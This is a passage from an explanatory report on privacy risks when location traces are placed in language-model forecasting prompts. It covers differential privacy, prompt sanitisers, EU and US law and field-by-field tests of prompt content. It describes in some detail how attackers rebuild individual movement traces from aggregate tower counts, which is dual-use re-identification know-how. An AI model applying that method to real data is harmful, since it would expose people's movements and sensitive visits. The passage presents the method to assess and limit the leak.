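Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a person's real trace makes any published result at most 2.7 times as likely as any other trace would. If an attacker knows everyone else's movements and thinks there is a 1% chance that this person visited a clinic, the published result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. Unlike the protection from *k*-anonymity, this guarantee doesn't depend on what auxiliary data the attacker has.

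Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning about groups. If a table shows that nearly everyone at a certain address on Sunday morning is there for a church service, a reader who knows that someone goes there at that time can infer that they probably attend the service. Andrés and colleagues stress that differential privacy keeps a person's risk about the same whether or not their data is included, but doesn't necessarily keep that risk low.

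Protecting a whole trace takes much more noise than protecting one point. Suppose a city publishes the number of people in each grid square for every hour of a week. Replacing one person's trace can change two counts per hour, one in the square they leave and one in the square they enter, or 336 counts over the week. The standard method with ε = 1 would add an average error of 336 people to every count. The counts would still be usable for a square with 10,000 people but not for one with 200. Protecting only one hour of each person's week would reduce the average error to two people. More refined methods add less noise, but they still need more for long traces than for short ones.

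Differential privacy is too strict for a prompt about one person. The prompt would have to look almost the same whoever the person was, as Andrés and colleagues point out for location searches, so the model could only make the same forecast for everyone. Differential privacy is better suited to statistics about many people and to training a model, where it can limit what the model memorises about each person.

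### Forecasts for neighbourhoods

Some forecasts don't need anyone's location trace in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a neighbourhood's residents move around. The prompt described the area's population and built environment, including incomes, car ownership and access to public transport. The model then rated measures such as how far people ranged from their usual centre as low, medium or high for its metropolitan area.

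The researchers worked out the right answers from phone data from 976,652 devices, using only neighbourhoods with at least 20 devices. The prompts contained the cut-off values between low, medium and high, but no individual's movements.

The best language model for each measure was right 43.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random guessing and 58.0% for conventional models trained on the data. For the variety of routes people took, the language models did barely better than chance. Abrar and colleagues suggest that such variety depends on individual routines, which neighbourhood statistics don't capture. A planner who wants to know which areas generate long journeys might accept this loss of accuracy. An app that has to predict one user's next stop can't use the method, which only makes predictions about whole areas.

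### Rebuilding traces from counts

Aggregate figures can also reveal individual movements if they are detailed enough. Xu and colleagues tried to recover individual traces using only the number of people at each phone tower in each time slot.

If a tower has three people at 17:00, the attack treats them as three unnamed positions. It then links every position at 17:00 to one at the next time slot so that the total cost of all the links is as low as possible. At night, the cost of a link is the distance between the two towers, because most people stay put. During the day, the attack assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. If $p_t$ is a person's current position, the expected next position is

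$$q = p_t + (p_t - p_{t-1})$$

and the cost of a link is the distance between *q* and the candidate tower. Someone who has just moved from kilometre 2 to kilometre 3 of a road should therefore appear near kilometre 4. Finally, the attack joins the separate days by matching each day's trace to a similar one on the next day.

Xu and colleagues report that this recovered 73% to 91% of the points in people's traces, in datasets of 15,500 and 100,000 people. The recovered traces have no names, but an attacker could search them like any other traces. The accuracy is less impressive for people who rarely move. In the smaller dataset, people spent 76% of their time at one tower, so guessing that they never left it would get about 76% of the points right.

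D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and ran it on public data. The original version reached at most 41%, while an improved version that also learned which places tended to follow each other reached 54% on GeoLife and 32% on taxis in Porto. They conclude that the leak is real but that the original figures probably overstate it.

Their tests were also limited, covering only 37 to 43 people from GeoLife and 197 taxis. The GeoLife traces came from different dates, so the researchers shifted them to a common starting time. They filled gaps by assuming that people had stayed where they were last seen. Taxis don't keep to the daily routines that the attack relies on.

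The attack needs exact counts of the same people in every time slot. In practice, phones run out of battery and people leave the city, so the total changes. Hiding small counts or adding noise would disrupt the links further. Xu and colleagues found that making the grid or the time slots coarser made little difference, so that may not be enough. Annual averages like those in the neighbourhood study are much safer, because they contain no sequence of positions to link. A forecaster who puts half-hourly counts for small areas into a prompt has less reason to assume that they are anonymous.

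### Running the model locally

If the model runs on the user's phone, the forecaster can keep the exact trace without sending it to anyone, so no outside provider has a log that could be stolen or a prompt to train on. Running a downloaded model on the forecaster's own server also removes the outside provider, but the forecaster still holds the data and may keep its own logs.

Neither arrangement protects against an app operator that has already collected the location trace. Even a phone that runs the model locally can reveal its location when it queries an online map for nearby venues. Downloading the city's full venue list in advance would avoid this.

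Running a language model locally can be slower. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) puts the typical delay on consumer hardware at 1 to 10 seconds per query, compared with 0.6 to 2 seconds for a call to a provider. This may matter little for forecasts, which a phone can prepare in the background. Accuracy is harder to judge. The small model in the LIMP study was good at labelling stays, but recognising that a past stay was lunch is easier than predicting the next stay.

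### Replacing details before sending a prompt

A prompt sanitiser is a program that finds private details in a prompt and replaces them before the prompt leaves the user's device. The simplest kind inserts placeholders such as "[PERSON]". Jathanna's system, SurrogateShield, inserts realistic false values, so "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise". The system keeps an encrypted table of the replacements on the device and uses it to restore the real values in the model's answer.

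Jathanna tested the system on 1,124 synthetic chat messages. Messages with false values scored 94.85% for similarity in meaning to the originals, while those with placeholders scored 81.59%. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, tried to recover 196 private values. It recovered none from the messages with false values and three from those with placeholders, too small a difference to show which method is safer. The sanitiser itself added 26 milliseconds per message.

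Places are harder to replace than names, because the answer depends on them. If a user asks for pharmacies near their home and the sanitiser substitutes an address in another city, the model recommends pharmacies in that city. SurrogateShield therefore keeps the street in such queries and changes only the house number, by 2 to 8. When a message mentions a sensitive topic such as abortion or domestic violence, it replaces the whole address, even though this makes the answer worse.

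Changing a house number hides little, because the real home is only a few doors away. If the sanitiser picks a new number in each conversation, someone with several conversations could estimate the real number from the middle of the range, much as an attacker averages noisy positions.

A forecaster could instead shift every coordinate in the trace by the same amount. An attacker could still match the layout to a real map, as happened with YJMob100K. The model also could not use any information it has about the real places, and might instead apply information about the places at the false coordinates.

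Sanitisers also look mainly for details that are private on their own. Jathanna acknowledges that SurrogateShield doesn't detect people who are identifiable from context, such as the only radiologist at a particular hospital. Version C of the school worker's week would probably pass through such a program unchanged, because it contains no name or address to replace.

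## When stripped location data still counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. A prompt in the form of version C contains no name, address or coordinates, but it may still be personal data. If it is, the forecaster needs a legal basis for sending it and must tell people what kinds of companies will receive it. American rules differ, and one of them covers precise location data even after a company has anonymised it.

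### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. Under Recital 26, in the law's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the data's holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology, so stripped location data can become personal data once an agent can name someone from it for a few dollars.

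Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. For example, an advertising firm that recognises the same browser on several websites has identified the browser's user.

One of the draft's examples is close to version B. A company receives precise positions from an app, removes all direct identifiers and stores each user's day as a 24-hour track. Only one user spends every weekday night in one particular residential building and office hours in one particular commercial building. Anyone reading the track can infer that user's home and work addresses, so the track fails one of the draft's three criteria for anonymity.

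The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be insignificant in practice.

### The Banco Popular case

In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and passed 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could link to a person (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*).

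Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. It argued that coded comments are always personal data, because somebody has the key.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the judgment, which the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, pseudonymised data need not be personal "in all cases and for every person". It can be non-personal for a recipient like Deloitte if the recipient can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking against other data. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

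It didn't need to, because the complaint was about the SRB's duty to inform people. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who everyone was. The EDPS therefore won on this issue, and the case went back to the lower court. The ruling interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court described that regulation's definition of personal data as essentially identical to the GDPR's.

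The Court also said that if a recipient takes data that is non-personal in its own hands and passes it to a third party that may well be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer and for the third party.

### A forecaster with the key, a provider without it

The forecaster in the running example has the table that links P3 to a particular clinic, and perhaps the user's account details too, so Version C is personal data when the forecaster holds it. Deleting the table might not change this. The EDPB's draft treats data as clearly not anonymous when someone is using it to evaluate or influence a specific person, and an app that shows users their own forecasts comes close to doing that. The forecaster must also tell its users which model provider, or what kind of company, will receive their data, even if the provider could never identify them.

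The provider's legal position depends on whose purposes it handles the data for. If it only answers the forecaster's prompts, it is probably a "processor", a company that handles data on another's behalf. The ruling didn't settle the question for processors, because the EDPS raised the point too late. Chiara describes two possible readings. A processor that can't identify anyone might fall outside the GDPR, or the answer might depend on whether the company giving the instructions can identify people. The EDPB's draft takes the second view, so version C would be personal data for the provider as well. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by outsourcing its work.

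A provider that uses the prompts for its own purposes, to train its own model, is in a different position. Under the draft, an agency analysing a shop's customer records must treat them as personal data because the shop can identify the customers. But when a hospital gives coded patient records to an independent research institute, their status depends on whether the institute can identify the patients.

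Such a provider might be able to identify the school worker from version C. It doesn't have the pool's booking list, but it may have the rest of the conversation and weeks of overlapping prompts. A contract that forbids re-identification helps only a little, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would want to identify these people.

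The provider may also have to consider thieves, dishonest employees and the person's acquaintances. In another of the draft's examples, however, a research institute with strong security disregards people who know the patients, because a leak is unlikely and would probably not reach them. By the same reasoning, the provider might not have to consider the swimming-club member if it guards the log well and soon deletes it.

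The table applies the ruling and the draft guidelines to the four versions. The last column assumes that the provider has only the prompts.

| Version | Forecaster with the original trace | Provider acting for the forecaster | Provider using the prompts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| C | Personal | Personal, under the EDPB's draft | Uncertain; more likely personal as prompts accumulate |
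| D | Personal | Personal, under the EDPB's draft | Probably anonymous for the school worker, less clearly for the night nurse |

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a few people, such as the night nurse, remain identifiable and the holder doesn't handle their records separately, the GDPR covers the entire dataset. A provider with a million version D weeks would therefore have to find the unusual ones before it could call the log anonymous.

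### Guidance and law still in draft

The EDPB's two main documents on the subject were still drafts at the time of the latest reports. The board published its draft on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and was still working on it in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). It adopted the anonymisation draft in July 2026, with comments open until 30 October.

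The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that would write a version of the Court's approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

That last part appears to go beyond the ruling. The Court had said that data made available to someone who can identify people is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that supplied it. Under the proposal, a forecaster that couldn't identify anyone could argue that it had never held personal data, even if it sold version C records to the pool's owner, who has a booking list.

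EU governments rejected the new definition in their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, which keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft from 3 September had said that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). That would have kept much of the proposal's effect without changing the definition.

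The governments also want the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. A provider that trains on location prompts could then concede that they are personal data and still have a legal basis for using them. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and negotiations will follow. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the Parliament's work, opposes changing the definition of personal data.

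### A relative test or a strict one

The same record can be personal data for one company and not for another under a relative test, while under a strict test it is personal data for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person.

One reason the Court gave for the relative test is that a company cannot fulfil some duties, such as giving information to the person concerned, if it has no way of finding out who that person is. The test also gives forecasters a reason to strip their prompts, since a provider might take on fewer obligations if it receives version C instead of version A. Critics of the strict test say that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything", a complaint repeated in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

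In *When data relate to us*, the campaign group EDRi argues the opposite, that data should stay protected when they are passed on. It warns that companies could avoid the law "simply by claiming they cannot re-identify" the data. EDRi also reads the ruling as basing identifiability on what anyone could reasonably do. This reading is too broad, because the Court counted only people who have, or may obtain, the means to identify someone.

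EDRi's worry about unverifiable claims is well founded for location data. A company that says it can't identify anyone may believe it and still be wrong, as YJMob100K's publishers were when they thought they had hidden the city. But the relative test, applied properly, already covers cross-checking and public maps. It gives the same answer as the strict test for versions A and B, since anyone can look up a home from its coordinates. The choice of test matters much more for version C, where identification usually requires a second record that few people have.

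### American orders against location brokers

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The FTC instead brings cases against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In December 2024 it announced cases against Mobilewalla and another broker, Gravy Analytics, and in January 2025 it finalized orders against both. The FTC alleged that Gravy had sold lists of people who attended events connected with medical conditions or places of worship. The orders restrict both companies' sale and use of data about visits to sensitive places, including clinics and churches. Gravy's order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

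The order against Mobilewalla also bars it from collecting data from advertising auctions except to take part in them. Bloomberg Government reported that in 2026 the FTC also moved to ban Kochava from selling sensitive location data.

These orders bind only the companies they name, but other companies can see from them what the FTC considers unfair. They also show that the FTC doesn't consider a location trace harmless just because it carries an advertising ID instead of a name. FTC staff wrote in 2024 that hashing an identifier doesn't make data anonymous either.

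### The Justice Department's bulk-data rule

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies linked to them. It covers precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices, and it applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The 1,000-device threshold does not apply to data on locations that appear on a government list.

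The rule is meant to protect national security, which helps explain why it applies whether or not names are removed. A foreign intelligence service could learn about a military base from the movements of the people who work there, without knowing who they are.

"Precise" here means within 1,000 metres. Near New York, rounding coordinates to two decimal places moves a point by at most about 700 metres, so the rule would still cover the rounded data. Version C contains no coordinates, so it would probably fall outside this part of the rule. Its clinic visits might still count as health data, which has a separate threshold of 10,000 people.

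The rule matters most to a forecaster when it is choosing a provider. An American company that pays a Chinese provider to process traces from more than 1,000 phones would probably need to meet federal security requirements first. If it instead downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers in the United States, it doesn't send the traces to the provider.

### State laws

Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have enacted new limits on the trade in location data, according to *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Maryland's law, passed in 2024 and in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including locations precise to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). Oregon has banned the sale of location data that precise since January 2026, and both states' bans apply even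 if the person consents to the sale.

Both laws exempt de-identified data, but California defines the term strictly. Data qualifies only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular consumer (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). The company must also take measures against re-identification, publicly commit not to attempt it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. A forecaster that deletes the venue IDs and sends the rest to a provider without such a contract would fail California's test, however thorough the deletion.

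The federal health-privacy rules known as HIPAA instead offer a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including every part of a date finer than the year and nearly all geography at postcode level or below. Version C's clinic visit on Thursday at 17:30 would probably fail this checklist. HIPAA binds hospitals and insurers but not most location apps, so much stricter rules can apply to a record of the visit in the clinic's files than to one on the patient's phone.

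### Data minimisation

Even when the GDPR allows a company to use personal data, the company may use only the data necessary for its purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, applies to every field in the record, whether or not the field is sensitive. Similarly, under Maryland law a company may collect only the personal data reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer requested, and may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary.

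The principle is useful because people often misjudge which fields are harmless, as they did with the scooters' battery range. A forecaster can't foresee every misuse of a field, but it can test whether the forecast gets worse without it.

This means the forecaster has to justify the data it sends. Since adding correct personal details didn't detectably improve Wang and colleagues' forecasts, a company would struggle to defend including them just in case. It would also have to justify how many days of history it sends and whether it includes the minutes in each time.

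It applies to venue IDs too, even in version A, where deleting them does little for privacy. If the model forecasts just as well without the IDs, the forecaster has no reason to send them.

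## What a forecasting prompt needs and what it can leave out

To justify including a field in the prompt, a forecaster has to know whether the forecast gets worse without it, but few studies test this. Most papers on forecasting with language models describe a single prompt and report its accuracy, which shows that the fields are enough together but not which ones are necessary. However, prompts differ considerably between papers, and a field that several systems omit is probably unnecessary.

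### What published prompts contain

LLM-Mob, from 2023, set the pattern for many later systems. *A Foundational Individual Mobility Prediction Model based on Open-Source Large Language Models* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses its prompt, which lists older stays, recent stays and the time at which the next stay begins. Including that time makes the task easier, but a live app wouldn't know it. Beneduce and colleagues, whose method later papers call LLM-ZS, also list older and recent visits separately, with 15 older visits and 6 recent ones, and ask for the five most likely next places. AgentMove, from 2025, adds data about the city's venues and a profile of the user derived from the user's own movements.

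The table compares how seven systems describe places and times.

| System | Place | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Mob | Place ID | Start, weekday, duration | Next place |
| LLM-ZS | Foursquare venue ID | Time of each visit | Five possible next places |
| MoBLLM | Arbitrary number | Start, weekday, usually duration | Next place |
| Llama-Mob | 500-metre grid cell | Day number, half-hour | Next 15 days |
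| ELLMob | Format unclear; the data has coded venues, categories and coordinates | Date and minute in the data | A whole day |
| UniMob | Mix of venue categories in a region | Time of day | Synthetic traces |
| Shenzhen test | Place label, category | Visit times | Ranking of 100 candidates |

Several of these formats were chosen for reasons other than privacy. For MoBLLM, Qin and colleagues numbered the places so that the model would learn routines instead of one city's geography. In *Llama-Mob*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024) mention the risk of leaking data through a provider's API, but they addressed it by running an open model themselves. Their prompt keeps each place's position on a grid, the same format that failed to hide Nagoya's identity in YJMob100K.

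*ELLMob* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates a person's likely day during an event such as a typhoon from about two months of earlier check-ins. To protect privacy, the researchers replaced user and venue IDs with irreversible codes, deleted the venues' names and paraphrased users' comments. But a sample record in the paper still has coordinates to three decimal places, a category as narrow as "clothing store", and the date and minute of the visit. Rounding to three decimals moves a point by at most about 55 metres north or south, so a map would often be enough to find the shop. The check-ins also came from public tweets, and anyone with a copy of those tweets could match the time and place to an account.

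One of ELLMob's prompts has the model describe what kind of life a routine suggests. In its example, someone who regularly visits a government office, an elementary school and a large supermarket might be a public servant or a parent. The forecasting system therefore performs attribute inference itself, and if it uses an outside provider, the provider's logs will contain the inferred attributes along with the visits.

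### Sending regions instead of places

In *All Cities are Equal*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the language model in UniMob a time and the mix of 14 venue categories in a starting region, such as the shares of offices and restaurants. The model never receives anyone's movement history. It predicts when the next trip will end and the mix of venues at the destination, and a separate model turns these predictions into synthetic traces. The researchers give privacy as the reason for mapping coordinates to regions.

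Without the language model's predictions, UniMob's error on trip distances in Guangzhou rose from 0.067 to 0.152, on a scale where 0 means that the synthetic and real distances have the same distribution. Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could identify the real traces used in training, and report success rates of at most 65%. They call this low, though guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the tested traces came from the training data. UniMob suits a planner who needs realistic traffic, but an app can't use it to predict one user's next stop because the prompt contains nothing about that user's habits.

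In *Pretrained Mobility Transformer*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) kept individual histories but replaced positions with census block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 residents. Their forecasting model isn't a language model, but a prompt could use the same areas. They chose block groups as a compromise, large enough to hide the exact location of a home or workplace. A person's combination of home and work block groups may still be rare. Block groups are larger than census blocks and smaller than tracts, so the median worker's anonymity set should be between the 1 that Golle and Partridge found for blocks and the 21 they found for tracts.

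The area codes also leaked some geography. Wu and colleagues gave their model no coordinates, yet it learned to represent nearby areas in similar ways. The correlation between similarity and distance was weak (−0.18 to −0.34 in their smallest model), but it confirms that someone with many users' traces can learn something about the map from shared codes alone.

### Whether the model uses the venue ID

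None of these studies replaced venue IDs with place labels while keeping everything else the same, so none measured how much removing the IDs worsens forecasts. The indirect evidence suggests the effect is close to zero.

A venue ID could help if it showed that two visits were to the same place, or if the model knew which venue the ID stood for. A place label such as P3 shows repeat visits equally well. Beneduce and colleagues' models seem not to have known which venues the IDs stood for, since the IDs the models made up belonged to no real venue. When GPT-4o explained a forecast, it pointed out that the user had often visited the places with certain IDs, and place labels would have supported the same explanation.

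MoBLLM provides stronger evidence that labels are enough. Qin and colleagues trained it on data from Beijing, New York and Hong Kong, then tested it on other cities, where the same numbers stood for different places. It still correctly predicted 28.7% of next check-ins among 15,785 places in Tokyo and 80.2% of metro destinations among 81 stations in Hangzhou. The model must have worked from the pattern of numbers within each prompt. This suggests that a forecaster could renumber the places for every request without losing much accuracy, although Qin and colleagues didn't test that.

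The argument for leaving out venue IDs is weaker for an agent that can query a place database, because it could use the ID to look up, for example, when a clinic closes. But the forecaster can look up the opening hours itself and put "closes at 18:00" in the prompt, so the agent gets the useful fact without being told the venue.

The effect of including names and addresses is also untested. A model's training data may well include information about a famous museum or a popular café, which could help it suggest somewhere new. Useful information about someone's own flat is unlikely to be in that data.

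### Six days of history and four personal details

To measure what history and personal details add, Wang and colleagues ran the same forecasts with different amounts of history, once without personal details and once with the person's age band, gender, occupation and income level. The main figures almost certainly come from GPT-5.5. The researchers call GPT-5 the main model in their abstract, but in their methods and results they name GPT-5.5 and treat GPT-5 as a replication. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of forecasts in which the model ranked the right place first among 100 candidates. Random guessing would score 1%.

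| Movements in the prompt | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Current location only | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same day until 14:00 | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Plus 1 earlier day | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Plus 2 earlier days | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Plus 6 earlier days | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The first row covers 500 people and the others 1,000.

Adding history more than tripled accuracy, which showed no sign of levelling off within the week. The forecasts were for a Monday, so the two most recent days were a weekend, and even six days of history contained no earlier Monday. Two or three weeks might help much more, because they would include weekly habits. In tests by Beneduce and colleagues, giving models 30 older visits instead of 15 raised their average score for including the right place among five guesses from 19.3% to 22.1%. With no older visits, the score fell by 58% in relative terms.

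The personal details made no detectable difference, regardless of how much history the prompt included. With six days of history, the 95% confidence interval for their effect was −1 to +2 percentage points. On a subset of 300 people, GPT-5 gained 1.0 point and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.7, both well within the range of chance. A conventional ranking model trained on the same task lost 0.9 points.

Personal details also didn't help when the model knew nothing else about a person, though that comparison is weak because 2.6% is barely better than guessing. The details were also coarse, and Wang and colleagues suggest that facts more closely tied to travel, such as household composition or access to a car, should be tested separately. For now, there is no good evidence for including any of the four details, and leaving them out is also safer for the forecast because wrong details reduced accuracy.

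Wang and colleagues tested predictions only for the 1,979 of the 5,000 residents who made a qualifying move in the four hours after 14:00. A real app would also have to predict when people will stay where they are, as they often do at night.

### Most correct forecasts are return visits

In the main Shenzhen test, 55.3% of the people went to a place they had already visited that week, and 44.7% went somewhere new. With six days of history and no personal details, the model was right in 33.1% of the first group and 0.4% of the second:

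$$0.553 \times 0.331 + 0.447 \times 0.004 \approx 0.185$$

About 183 of its 185 correct forecasts were return visits. For new places, it did worse than a random guess.

The other studies found the same pattern. Qin and colleagues grouped their results by the correct place's share of the history in the prompt. The table shows the results for LLM-Mob with GPT-4o mini on GeoLife.

| Right place's share of the history | LLM-Mob | MoBLLM |
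|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% |
| Up to 20% | 29.9% | 44.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 66.8% | 77.4% |
| Over 50% | 90.1% | 87.6% |

In Beneduce and colleagues' New York data, every correct forecast was a place already in the prompt. Of these forecasts, 55.9% were in both the older and the recent lists of visits, 31.0% were only in the older list, and 13.1% were only in the recent one.

Their prompt made this almost inevitable, since a model can't guess the long code of a venue it has never seen. The same goes for Qin and colleagues' numbers. The Shenzhen evidence is better because the candidate list included the new place, so the model could have picked it.

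### The same repetition helps an attacker

Predicting return visits requires a record of where the person keeps going back to. For the school worker's week, with the nights at home included, that record could be as short as this:

| Place | Visits | Last visit |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 7 | Sunday |
| School | 5 | Friday |
| Church | 1 | Sunday |
| Clinic | 1 | Thursday |
| Pool | 1 | Tuesday |

An attacker who matches people by how often they visit each place, as Naini and colleagues did, would want the same table. The forecast depends on those visit counts, so the prompt can't leave them out. A longer history also helps both the forecaster and the attacker. Six extra days of history more than tripled forecast accuracy in Shenzhen, and in Singapore, using a month of records instead of a week more than tripled the estimated share of users an attacker could match.

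But to predict a return visit, the model needs the prompt to show that two stays were at the same place. The prompt doesn't need to include the place's location or use the same label for it as yesterday's prompt. An attacker, by contrast, has to connect the repeated stays to something outside the prompt, such as an address, an older record or another prompt.

A person's particular combination of home and workplace singles them out, and place labels hide that combination. Using new labels for each request also stops an attacker from following a place between prompts by its label, while keeping every repeat visit within a prompt visible. Returning to the same place every day isn't distinctive by itself, because most people with a job do it.

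### When distance helps and when it misleads

Wang and colleagues also tested prompts that omit the distance to each candidate. The effect of the omission depended entirely on how they chose the 99 decoys.

In the main test, the decoys were the places nearest to the person, typically 0.3 km away. Wang and colleagues added the true destination however far away it was, so it was the farthest of the 100 candidates in 61.7% of lists. The model tended to choose nearby places, so the distances led it to wrong answers. In a second test, the decoys were popular places from across the city, typically 17.8 km away, while the true destination was typically 0.7 km away, so choosing nearby places led to the right answer.

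| Method | Nearby decoys | Popular decoys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with distances | 21.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 without distances | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| Most visited place, then most recent | 32.0% | 43.8% |
| Always the nearest | 1.8% | 65.2% |
| Always the farthest | 61.6% | 0.2% |

The first three rows cover the same 300 people, and the last two cover all 1,979. Removing the distances raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 7.7 points with nearby decoys and lowered it by 22.3 points with popular ones. Accuracy changed in the same directions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude lost only 7.7 points with popular decoys.

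Neither set of decoys resembles a real person's choices. People don't consider only the hundred nearest places, and few people leaving work are choosing between one nearby shop and 99 places across the city. It is therefore unknown how much distances would help a working app. Since a list of distances can help an attacker locate the person, the app could keep the distances on the phone and use them there to adjust the model's ranking.

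### Forecasting without an outside model

The third row of the table is a simple rule that ranks the candidates by how often the person has visited them and breaks ties in favour of the most recent visit. A phone can apply it instantly without sending any data. On the main test of 1,000 people, the rule was right 33.0% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the language model.

With popular decoys, the language model scored 64.3% and this rule scored 43.8%. Only about 55% of destinations were return visits, so the model must have predicted some new places correctly. But picking the nearest candidate did just as well, and a phone can do that too. Without distances, GPT-5.5 scored slightly below the counting rule in both tests, by margins small enough to be chance in a sample of 300. On this evidence, the model predicts about as well as simple counting when it has only a week of history and categories.

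No single rule did best on both tests, and someone building an app wouldn't know in advance which one suits its users. A language model may also do better in situations these tests leave out, such as a typhoon or a public holiday. Still, a forecaster should try the counting rule first, because any accuracy it provides doesn't require putting location data in a prompt.

Forecasters can also run a small trained model on their own computers. Llama-Mob, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on traces from one Japanese city and worked in others. An extension of the method to single check-ins in New York predicted 25.2% of next venues correctly, compared with 27.3% for the best specialised model. However, forecasting 15 days of one person's movements took nearly four minutes on average, and a model trained on people's traces may memorise them.

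### The fields compared

In this table, "untested" means that no study in this section compared forecasts with and without the field, or with and without the substitute.

| Field | Measured value for the forecast | What it discloses | Less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | Untested; the Shenzhen prompts had none | Which prompts belong to the same person | No ID, or a new one for each request |
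| Venue ID | Untested; probably no more than a label adds | The exact venue, to anyone with the place database | Place label (untested) |
| Name or address | Untested; might help with new places | The exact place and, for a home, the household | Label and category (untested) |
| Coordinates | Untested; MoBLLM works without them | Home, workplace and most venues | Place label (untested); a grid cell still shows the layout |
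| Place label | Untested by removal; probably large, since about 183 of 185 correct forecasts were return visits | Routine, and a longer record if the label never changes | Fresh labels for each request (untested) |
| Category | Untested; MoBLLM works without it | The kind of place, such as a clinic or church | Broad category (untested) |
| Time | Untested | Working hours, and a match with booking lists or timetables | Half-hour or part of the day (untested) |
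| Distance | From a loss of 7.7 points to a gain of 22.3 with GPT-5.5 | The layout of places, and sometimes their location | Adjust the ranking on the phone (untested) |
| Age, gender, occupation, income | No detectable gain; another person's details cost about 5 points | The details themselves | Leave them out |
| Length of history | From 5.6% to 18.5% with six earlier days | More repeat visits and more unusual days | Only the relevant stays (untested) |

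The list of candidates can also reveal where the person is, as the nearby decoys in Shenzhen probably did. Only about 8 of the 100 candidates in those lists were places the person had already visited. If the prompt had listed only those places and the option "somewhere else", the model would have made about two fewer correct forecasts in a thousand. A shorter list might also have helped the model, because with six days of history, GPT-5.5 returned all 100 candidates exactly once in only 61.2% of its answers.

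### The school worker's prompt on a Tuesday

Suppose the school worker's phone needs a forecast at 16:10 on Tuesday, as the person leaves work. Even version C of the week would show the provider the clinic and church visits, which would help little in predicting a Tuesday evening.

Sending the last six days is a poor choice here. They reach back only to Wednesday, so they include the clinic and the church but miss last Tuesday's swim. The phone could instead keep a month of history and send only what happened after work on the last four Tuesdays. If the person swam on three of them, the prompt might look like this:

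```
TASK        Rank the candidates for this person's next stop.
HISTORY     Stops after work on the last four Tuesdays
            1 week ago    P1, P2
            2 weeks ago   P1, P2
            3 weeks ago   P1
            4 weeks ago   P1, P2
NOW         Tuesday, late afternoon, leaving work
CANDIDATES  P1, P2, somewhere else
```

P1 is home and P2 is the pool, but only the phone stores the key to these labels, and it picks new labels for the next request. The swimming-club member could do almost nothing with this record, because it mentions no pool or school and many people go to one of two places after work.

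On Thursday, the same filter would include the clinic visit again. The phone can prevent that by dropping any place the person has visited only once in the month. If the visit was the first of a course of weekly treatments, the forecasts would miss the second appointment, and the phone would need a rule for whether to reveal the later ones.

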